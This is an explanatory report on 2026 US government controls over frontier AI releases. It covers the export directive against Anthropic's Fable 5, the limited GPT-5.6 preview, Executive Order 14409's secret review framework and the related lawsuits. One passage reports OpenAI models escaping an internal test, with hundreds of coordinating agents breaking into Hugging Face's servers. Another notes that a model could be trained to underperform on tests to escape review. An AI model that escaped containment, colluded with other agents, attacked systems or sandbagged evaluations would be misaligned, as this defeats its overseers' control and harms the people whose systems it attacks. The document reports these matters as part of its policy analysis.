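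The House vote is useful but not conclusive evidence. One chamber can't change or authoritatively interpret a statute that both passed in 2018, and legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that officials already claim. The bill is more persuasive alongside the advisory opinions, because BIS had said for years that remote use fell outside its rules and the House voted to change that.

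For future directives, the bill would settle much of the argument about the engineer's prompt if it became law. It would not by itself make Canada a military-intelligence risk or supply the missing process that section 4817 requires.

### Other routes the department had

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish an entry in the 0Y521 holding category of the Commerce Control List once it has identified which technical features of a model concern it. Developers would then know the threshold before releasing a model, and the same entry would apply to all of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But publishing an entry would take longer than sending a letter, and officials believed they had only hours. An entry would also not settle whether remote use counts as an export, because listing an item does not make every use of it an export.

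The administration could instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control already uses that act to stop companies from providing some "cloud-based services" to Russia. The act covers foreigners' transactions and property interests as well as exports, so it is better suited to a service that stays on American servers.

Relying on emergency powers would also raise problems. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the sanctions office has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter. Executive Order 13873 would hardly cover a Canadian engineer using an American model. A president who declared a new emergency would have to explain it publicly.

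### Whether a court could review the letter

ECRA exempts most of the department's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can't challenge them in the ordinary kind of lawsuit, in which a judge examines the agency's record. In Anthropic's separate case over its Pentagon designation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim." A judge hearing a challenge to the export letter, however, might never see the evaluation that Kessler mentioned.

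The exemption covers only certain sections of one statute, however, so the Constitution and ECRA's own limits still apply. A plaintiff can therefore argue that Lutnick violated the Constitution or did something that Congress never authorized. Courts hear the second kind of claim even when Congress has barred the usual kind of lawsuit, but they tend to require a clear violation of the statute, and merely having the better reading of it is rarely enough.

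Under that standard, the lack of a public process would be a good point to challenge, because the text of section 4817 requires one. But a plaintiff who won on that point would still have to defeat the other ground, section 744.22. Proving that remote use is not an export would defeat both grounds, since each depends on an export. The advisory opinions would support that argument, although a judge might find the question too debatable for this kind of claim.

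Anthropic's one other way to get a hearing was to keep Fable 5 running and contest the letter at the hearing that must come before any civil fine. That would have risked a fine for the company and criminal prosecution for its executives.

### The First Amendment

The first free speech issue is statutory. Congress has barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials." Section 4813(b) of ECRA also stops the department from controlling items that the emergency powers act protects, and section 4817 repeats the rule for emerging technology. These provisions contradict the Harvard Law Review essay, which describes export control as lacking this limit.

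An answer written in English looks much like informational material. The government could respond that sanctions rules protect materials that already exist, and that the model writes an answer only when someone asks. The model's weights already exist, but customers don't receive them.

The constitutional argument usually begins with *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed an export license to publish his encryption program. A federal district court held that his source code was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit declined to say the same of object code, because it gives instructions to a machine. The appeals court's decision is not binding precedent. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude from this history that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They think it probably also protects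 text that a person uses a model to produce.

On that account, users have the best First Amendment claim. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that a person using a language model is both speaker and listener, so the government restricts expression when it controls how people use the model. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called for test cases and asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to bring them.

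The engineer would be a poor plaintiff, since foreign citizens abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution. Her American employer and Anthropic do, as she would if she lived in San Francisco. The department would answer that it was restricting a hacking tool because of what it could do, regardless of the opinions users expressed with it. In thezvi's view, the government already regulates many things that are as much speech as an AI model, and if courts protected all use of existing models, officials would try to stop developers from training dangerous ones.

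A license requirement is also a prior restraint, meaning that people need official permission before they speak. Mark and Scher, who favor government approval of dangerous models, think a licensing system could survive this objection because its procedures would protect developers. Lutnick's letter had few such protections, so that reason does not apply to it. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require Congress to pass a new law before an agency takes on a power this important.

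Anthropic might still have lost, because judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, and it remains unsettled whether making a model available is speech.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The customer that sued over the loss of Fable 5 was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, in a similar position to the imaginary engineer.

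Legion LegalTech alleged that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, the emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud and that the materials were informational. The company asked the court to strike down the directive and, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026), to restore its access while the case went on. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act conflicts with ECRA's exemption from that act, so the claim that Lutnick exceeded ECRA itself probably matters more.

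To have standing, Legion must show that the directive harmed it and that a court order could help. Legion had a contract to use the model, and its complaint called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential."

Causation is more complicated because Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and Anthropic cut Legion off. The letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans in the United States, so the government could blame the company for the loss there. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's answer that Anthropic "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences." The link is more direct for the Canadian developers because Anthropic could not lawfully have served them without a license, even if it had been able to sort its users perfectly.

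Anthropic did not join the case. When The Next Web asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. At the time, Anthropic was negotiating with the officials Legion was suing, and a settlement seemed likely to restore its product sooner than a lawsuit could.

The settlement came a week after Legion sued. Once Lutnick had withdrawn the requirement and Fable 5 was back, there was no directive left to strike down, so the government could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Legion could fairly object, because courts are wary of letting a defendant end a lawsuit by stopping conduct it remains free to resume, and Lutnick expressly reserved the right to restore the controls. To avoid dismissal, Legion would still have to persuade a judge that another shutdown was a real possibility.

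The press had reported no ruling by early December 2026. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the department's reading of "export" will stay untested until it sends another such letter and someone sues quickly enough.

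## The limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, 2026, the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed his controls on Anthropic. The public got access on July 9. Officials had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers, and it agreed, although it had received no letter and faced no license requirement. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

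### What OpenAI agreed to

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown government officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At their request, it was starting with a preview for organizations it described as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government." OpenAI would keep testing during the preview and hoped to open all three models to everyone "in the coming weeks."

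According to OpenAI's account in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), officials knew that the company planned a broad launch very soon and supported the plan unless the extra testing raised concerns. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no end date for the preview and did not explain what kind of finding would prolong it.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it considered it "the strongest path to broader availability." But it objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default," because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The post began "Bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

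OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios reported that the company knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the total to about 20.

### Why officials wanted a delay

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

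OpenAI's tests partly support that concern. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, Sol was competitive with the preview version of Mythos while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Cyber Critical," a danger threshold in the company's safety rules. But the company acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools. It had already spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years of one chip's time, on automated searches for jailbreaks.

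The reason for holding back Terra is less obvious, since OpenAI described its performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. All three new models improved at hacking when they had more time to reason, so officials may have had a case for restricting the cheaper ones too, but they never published one.

### Who chose the customers

According to Axios' source, the request came from two White House offices, one that handles science and technology policy and one that the National Cyber Director heads. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on June 24. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* instead describes the conversation as a call to warn Altman against releasing the model publicly without prior approval.

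Altman told his staff about the limited preview that same Wednesday. In a memo the next day, quoted by The Information, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer." OpenAI's public phrase, "shared with the government," is much milder and could mean that officials only received a list. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports a third version from company executives, who told reporters that OpenAI sent a list of names and got feedback. They could not share details of how the White House approved customers. Nobody has disclosed whether officials removed any names, which would show how much of the choosing they did.

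In the first-hand reporting, Axios attributes the approval of the 20 or so companies to "the government," and *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) attributes it to the Trump administration. Neither names Lutnick as the approver, although on the day GPT-5.6 came out he signed the list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5. OpenAI had not named any of the customers.

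### The July release and the White House's denial

During the preview, CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that it would release all three models on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that each company alone decides when and how widely to release a model, citing the President's June 2 executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing.

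The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to get permission. But the denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, and *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. Even without formal power to approve a launch, officials can still be able to stop it by objecting.

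Altman sounded more content by July 9. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. He did not list the changes. He said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick," and that he expected the next one to go more smoothly.

On July 17, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to dictate who gets early access to frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had previously picked its own early users through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same through a similar program called Daybreak. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future releases of this kind. A source also said that Gold Eagle, a new government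 clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The White House repeated to CNBC that it does not approve private releases and that all testing is voluntary.

The change was probably less sudden than CNBC's account suggests, because in late June officials had already approved the first users of GPT-5.6 and the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5. CNBC's anonymous sources were partly describing plans, so the story is better evidence of what officials intended than of how they treated any later model.

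### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

Officials may ask a company, even forcefully, to do something they cannot order it to do. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered when persuasion becomes coercion. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. The NRA alleged that after a 2018 school shooting, she privately offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation, because an official may not coerce a private company in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

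To decide whether an official threatened a company, courts look at the whole context, including the official's authority over the company, the wording and tone of the message, any mention of bad consequences, and how the company understood the message. No single factor is decisive.

The two White House offices that made the request do not regulate OpenAI. Lutnick's position was different because his department had used its export powers against a direct competitor 12 days before he spoke to Altman. Lawyers disputed whether those powers covered access to a model, but Mayer Brown warned in June that, on the department's reasoning, other AI companies could face the same treatment. A company deciding whether to refuse would have to consider the risk of a shutdown before any court ruled on the dispute. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found unlawful pressure by a Rhode Island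 commission that could recommend prosecuting booksellers but could not punish them itself.

No text of the request is public, so its wording is difficult to judge. OpenAI says it was "asked," which suggests persuasion, while Tom's Hardware describes a warning not to release the model without approval, which is much closer to an order. A court would need testimony from Altman and Lutnick, or notes of their conversation, to choose between the two accounts.

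No published account describes an official threatening OpenAI with a penalty. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, because Altman knew what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler's remark that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" is closer to an explicit warning, but he made it on July 14, after GPT-5.6's general release, so it can't have influenced OpenAI's decision in June. The next developer to receive a request could cite it as context.

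It is also unclear how OpenAI understood the request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company contrasted its voluntary cooperation with Anthropic's situation. OpenAI had been working with officials since before the June 12 directive, which suggests that fear of a similar directive was not its only motive. But it gave up its planned launch and accepted limits it disliked, and its talk of the "strongest path" to a broad release implies that it expected a worse outcome if it refused.

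These facts would support a serious argument that OpenAI was under pressure, but not a strong claim under *Vullo*, which protects speech. Vullo allegedly wanted to hurt an advocacy group because of its views, whereas the officials dealing with OpenAI said they wanted to keep hacking tools from criminals and spies. OpenAI would have to show that releasing a model is speech, which courts have not settled, and that officials were trying to suppress it. The constitutional claim would be far stronger if officials had asked for different answers on political questions among the undisclosed "many changes," but nothing in the public accounts indicates that they did.

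### Who could challenge a request

Although OpenAI had the best legal claim, it had the least reason to sue. A lawsuit would have antagonized the officials whose support it wanted and would almost certainly have taken longer than the 13-day preview.

A customer left out of the preview would have trouble proving who was responsible. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue federal officials for allegedly pressuring companies to remove their posts. The companies had their own reasons for moderating content, and the plaintiffs could not adequately link their past injuries to the officials or show that future injuries were likely. A software company without early access to GPT-5.6 would not know whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never put it on the list, and it would have had the model by July 9 in either case.

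Winning damages from an official is also difficult. After the NRA won in the Supreme Court, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Ordinary administrative law offers little more help, because courts generally review only final agency decisions that have legal consequences.

### The case for informal requests

The most obvious advantage of a request is speed. OpenAI's preview began two days after Altman spoke to Lutnick, and the government didn't have to write a rule or find a statute that applied. The terms were also easy to change. OpenAI planned to add customers, including some international partners, within a week, and could do so without waiting for a new letter or a license.

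The request also did less damage than the directive to Anthropic. Businesses had built Fable 5 into their products before it disappeared, whereas OpenAI's customers kept their existing models and waited two weeks for a better one. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive," so the added testing may have been useful. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* notes that OpenAI would be harder to blame for a later disaster if the government had been involved in the release.

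A request sets no legal precedent, which is attractive when the law is this uncertain. Officials did not have to stretch the definition of an export further, and OpenAI did not have to concede that they could. But without a precedent, the next developer cannot hold officials to the terms OpenAI got.

### The case against them

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." The lack of a record is a particular problem because officials and the company describe the same events so differently. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent on August 3, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for changes it sought from developers "formally or informally," including when it raised the possibility of export controls. They also asked how officials documented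 those requests under federal records law, and how a company could receive notice, offer technical evidence and appeal. They requested answers within 30 days.

Without published criteria, officials can also give early access as a favor. A two-week head start could help a security company find flaws before its competitors, or help any business build a product on the new model sooner. Membership in the trusted partner program may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America," according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. After the Anthropic directive, Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, had warned that companies would be "competing for political favors," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The Center for American Progress imagines officials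 giving one political party a new model before an election and withholding it from the other. There is no evidence of favoritism in the choice of the first 20 customers, but outsiders can't rule it out because the customers' names and the selection criteria are secret.

Allies of the administration also objected. David Sacks, who had defended the controls on Anthropic, warned that restricting American models could make the country lose its lead over China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up at cybersecurity, though CAISI tested Kimi K3 a month later and found it far behind. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he favored clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

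## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

The White House official who denied that anyone had approved GPT-5.6 relied on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure for reviewing the most capable models before release. The agencies finished a seven-page framework on time, and officials went over it with invited companies on August 4. The White House has refused to publish it.

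### What the order says

The order's review provisions concern AI models' hacking abilities. Section 3, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Under this wording, a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

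The Biden administration's reporting proposal used a public threshold of 10^26 operations, which a developer could check before training began. The new threshold is not public, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate." The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

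The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination, but the order is unclear about what that includes. Under a grammatical reading, the Director determines the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as also giving the Director the final decision on each model, in which case the same official would set the threshold and apply it.

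| Official | Part in designing the tests and the framework | Part in the determination |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Treasury | Joint lead | None stated |
| Secretary of War, through the NSA Director | Joint lead | The NSA Director decides |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of its cybersecurity agency | Joint lead | The agency's head advises |
| White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director | Consulted | The National Cyber Director advises |
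| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted | Advises |
| Secretary of Commerce, through the NIST Director | Consulted | None stated |

Commerce's formal role is therefore minor. It advises on the design through NIST, the parent of CAISI, and the order never mentions BIS. Treasury has a larger role because it also leads Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July.

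Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model counts as covered. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Some press accounts incorrectly describe the period as 30 days before public release.

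Section 3 also says that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause applies only to section 3, so it does not rule out the government blocking a release under other powers. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including BIS's power over exports, which Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the no-licensing clause.

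### The draft President Trump rejected

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on Thursday, May 21, but canceled the signing hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that David Sacks had raised the industry's concerns with Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary system might someday become mandatory. According to other reports, Trump canceled because chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

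The draft already contained the no-licensing clause, word for word. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes in the signed version. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also has officials consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director of NIST, rather than just the director, which added Lutnick to the process.

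The shorter period matters for the argument about China. In the spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. A 90-day review would take up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day review about an eighth. These figures overstate the loss, since a developer can keep working on its next model while officials review the last one.

Sacks's third objection applied equally to the version Trump signed. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway."

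### What companies learned about the framework

Almost everything known about the framework's terms comes from unnamed people who attended officials' briefings or heard from those who did. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of August 4 that these companies had not yet seen details. Both reports can be true if officials had not yet shown the companies the final text.

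The meeting that day was for company staff, not chief executives. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those attending, and other reports add Google. Axios reported in September that the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies it consulted have been working largely from memory.

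The sources describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but they say the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." One source told Axios that the government's definition amounts to telling developers "you know what I mean." The classified threshold may make the definition more precise, but only for companies that learn what the threshold is.

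Open-weight models are outside the framework, which reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The framework therefore leaves out the best Chinese models, whose developers publish the weights. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. A month's private review does little to control a model that anyone can download afterward, and it does nothing if a developer in Beijing declines to take part. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

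During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, it is a major concession, because developers use unreleased models in their own work. But the limit may instead be on government employees, since the order lists "insider-risk" among the protections that apply when the government gets access.

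The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, could also benefit from a month with a model that is unusually good at hacking. The order calls for limits on "use," but the public does not know whether they prevent the NSA from using a model for more than testing.

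Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to their release versions. That makes sense if the purpose is to test what customers will get, but it would not have helped in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack happened during development, before a review of a nearly finished model would begin. Independent investigators later found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Axios reports that the framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about such incidents involving unreleased models.

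It is still unknown which office a developer should contact, who runs the tests, how officials choose trusted partners, and whether those partners can include foreign governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked on October 13 whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. By then, British testers had been examining American models before release for about two years.

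The White House had still not published the framework in early November. In August, officials had told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

### A hypothetical model, day by day

Suppose an American developer has nearly finished a closed model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer wants to give hospitals and banks a few weeks to repair their systems before everyone else can use the model.

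The developer first asks the government whether the model is covered. Officials compare it with the classified threshold, but the order sets no deadline for their answer. If the model falls below the threshold, the procedure ends and the developer can launch. If officials say the model is covered and the developer disagrees, it has no known way to appeal, though it can decline to continue with the procedure.

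Day 1 begins when the developer gives the government access. Officials from several agencies test the model in a secure environment while the developer's engineers answer questions. The developer also sends the White House a list of the customers it wants to include, and officials tell it which ones they have cleared.

The order does not specify what happens if testers find a way around a model's safeguards on day 20 and the developer's engineers say a proper repair will take three weeks. It sets no standard for passing the review and gives officials no power to extend the 30 days. Officials can ask the developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6. If it refuses, BIS could send an is-informed letter, although lawyers dispute whether export law covers online access.

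If the developer does not wait for the repair, the hospitals and banks receive the model on day 31, and the public gets it on day 44 after a 13-day preview, as long as GPT-5.6's. If the developer waits until the repair is finished on day 41 and then holds a preview of the same length, the public launch moves to day 54. Rivals might release their own models in that time, since the leading developers release new ones every few weeks or months.

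### Reviews in practice since August

Some reviews began before the framework existed. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

The best evidence of what officials did next is the government's index of withheld documents. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director answered a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that wants the framework released. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which includes 27 emails and a letter from Commerce, all sent to AI laboratories between June 25 and September 17. These records identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model."

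If the government's index uses the word "cleared" as Bot Mutiny's summary does, it supports Sam Altman's account that officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers. The first of the 28 records is dated June 25, the same day as his memo to staff and the day before the preview. The index does not show whether officials ever rejected a name.

The records also suggest that officials kept clearing partners after completing the framework. During this period, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September 9. Axios called it the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, which the company had said GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate for a covered frontier model, but the index does not name the models. The index also ends too early to show how officials handled newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

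### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has said little publicly to defend its decision not to publish the framework. The official who announced that the framework was complete told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified. People familiar with the August meeting told the Daily Signal that the administration withheld the document for national security reasons and because it was changing.

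Security is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry American officials most. There is also a reasonable case for keeping companies' security arrangements and customer lists confidential, since developers might share less if competitors could read what they submit. Officials can also revise a private document faster than a published rule, which is useful when models improve every few months.

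These reasons are much weaker for the rest of the framework. Neil Chilson, now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." A page explaining whom to contact, how long each step takes and how to dispute a decision would not help anyone cheat on a test. Even if the framework changes often, the government could publish it and date each version, as developers do with their own safety policies.

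Smaller developers complain that companies officials did not invite may decline to join because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although Nvidia, which publishes many open models, attended. Some of these developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. But developers of open models avoid a delay that may last a month or more for their largest competitors. Nobody has shown that customers treat a review as a mark of quality, and doing so would be difficult while the reviews stay secret.

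Customers have more reason to worry about the trusted partner lists. A bank outside the program can't tell whether its rivals have had a new model for weeks, or what it would have to do to qualify. The order says early access should strengthen critical infrastructure, and elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The partners that laboratories propose may be very different from these institutions, because the government's index says the lists were derived from the laboratories' confidential customer lists.

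The five Democratic senators' August 3 questions about notice and appeal also apply to the framework. Representative Lori Trahan said that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned." Semafor reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led what Stan calls a left-right coalition in a September letter asking for the framework. The coalition wrote that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of the review.

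The Federation of American Scientists has proposed two changes. One would have federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluation standards, while federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The centers do not depend on developers for money, but several work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. An extra assessor would also need time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

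The federation's other proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. This is easier to defend because it would cost little and reveal nothing about the tests. A hospital network could see whether it qualified, and Congress could check whether listed organizations met the criteria. Publishing them would also give Commerce a clear public role in a program where its role is now marginal.

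### The Freedom of Information Act lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agencies' records, subject to nine exemptions. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked BIS on August 7 for the framework's complete text, and the group also sent requests to three other agencies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed his own request. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group seeks only the unclassified rules and the names of participants, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that delay would make the records nearly useless because new models keep passing through the review.

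The parties agreed in September on a shorter list of records. On October 30, the government said it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, but would not release any part of them despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
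| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce letter about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The claim that it applies to the framework is surprising because a White House official had described the document as unclassified in August, and other officials had shown it to companies. The government may have classified it later. Rules President Obama issued in 2009 allow this even after someone has requested a record, if senior officials take part. Or the version companies saw may have left out classified passages. In that case, the government would have to explain why it can't release the rest, since the act requires agencies to separate what they can disclose from what they cannot.

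The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. The act protects technical warnings and defenses that companies share with the government. A description of a hacking technique would qualify, but a list of customers or a set of procedures would not obviously qualify.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including drafts, lawyers' opinions and some communications with the President. Courts generally don't let agencies use it to withhold rules they are already applying. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that documents exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests were not internal. The AI companies that received a draft of the framework and sent back edits had their own interests. The exemption fits the draft executive order much better,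 because the record of that draft reportedly includes a discussion with Justice Department lawyers.

The draft order is also the only record the government identified in response to a request for the framework's legal authority. Order 14409 itself cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States." If the Exemption 5 claim succeeds, the public may never see officials' fuller explanation of what authorizes the program. A purely voluntary program may need little authority, since an official can ask a question without a statute. But the explanation would matter if officials began to penalize companies that refused to take part.

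The emails about trusted partners are a harder case under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information obtained from outside the government, such as OpenAI's customer list. But the government itself decides which customers to clear, so a judge might order officials to release the number of approvals and refusals with the names removed. That would be enough to answer the question about GPT-5.6.

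Protect Democracy has a reasonable chance of getting at least part of the framework. Judges decide these cases afresh and can read the documents in private, so the group gets a better hearing than a developer would under export law. But judges usually accept officials' sworn statements about national security, and a case can take years. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

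### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 might require officials to open the meetings to the public. The act applies to groups that include people from outside government and that officials set up or use to get advice. Such a group normally needs a charter, a balanced membership and public meetings. If the act covered the August 4 meeting, officials would have had to announce it beforehand and let smaller developers watch.

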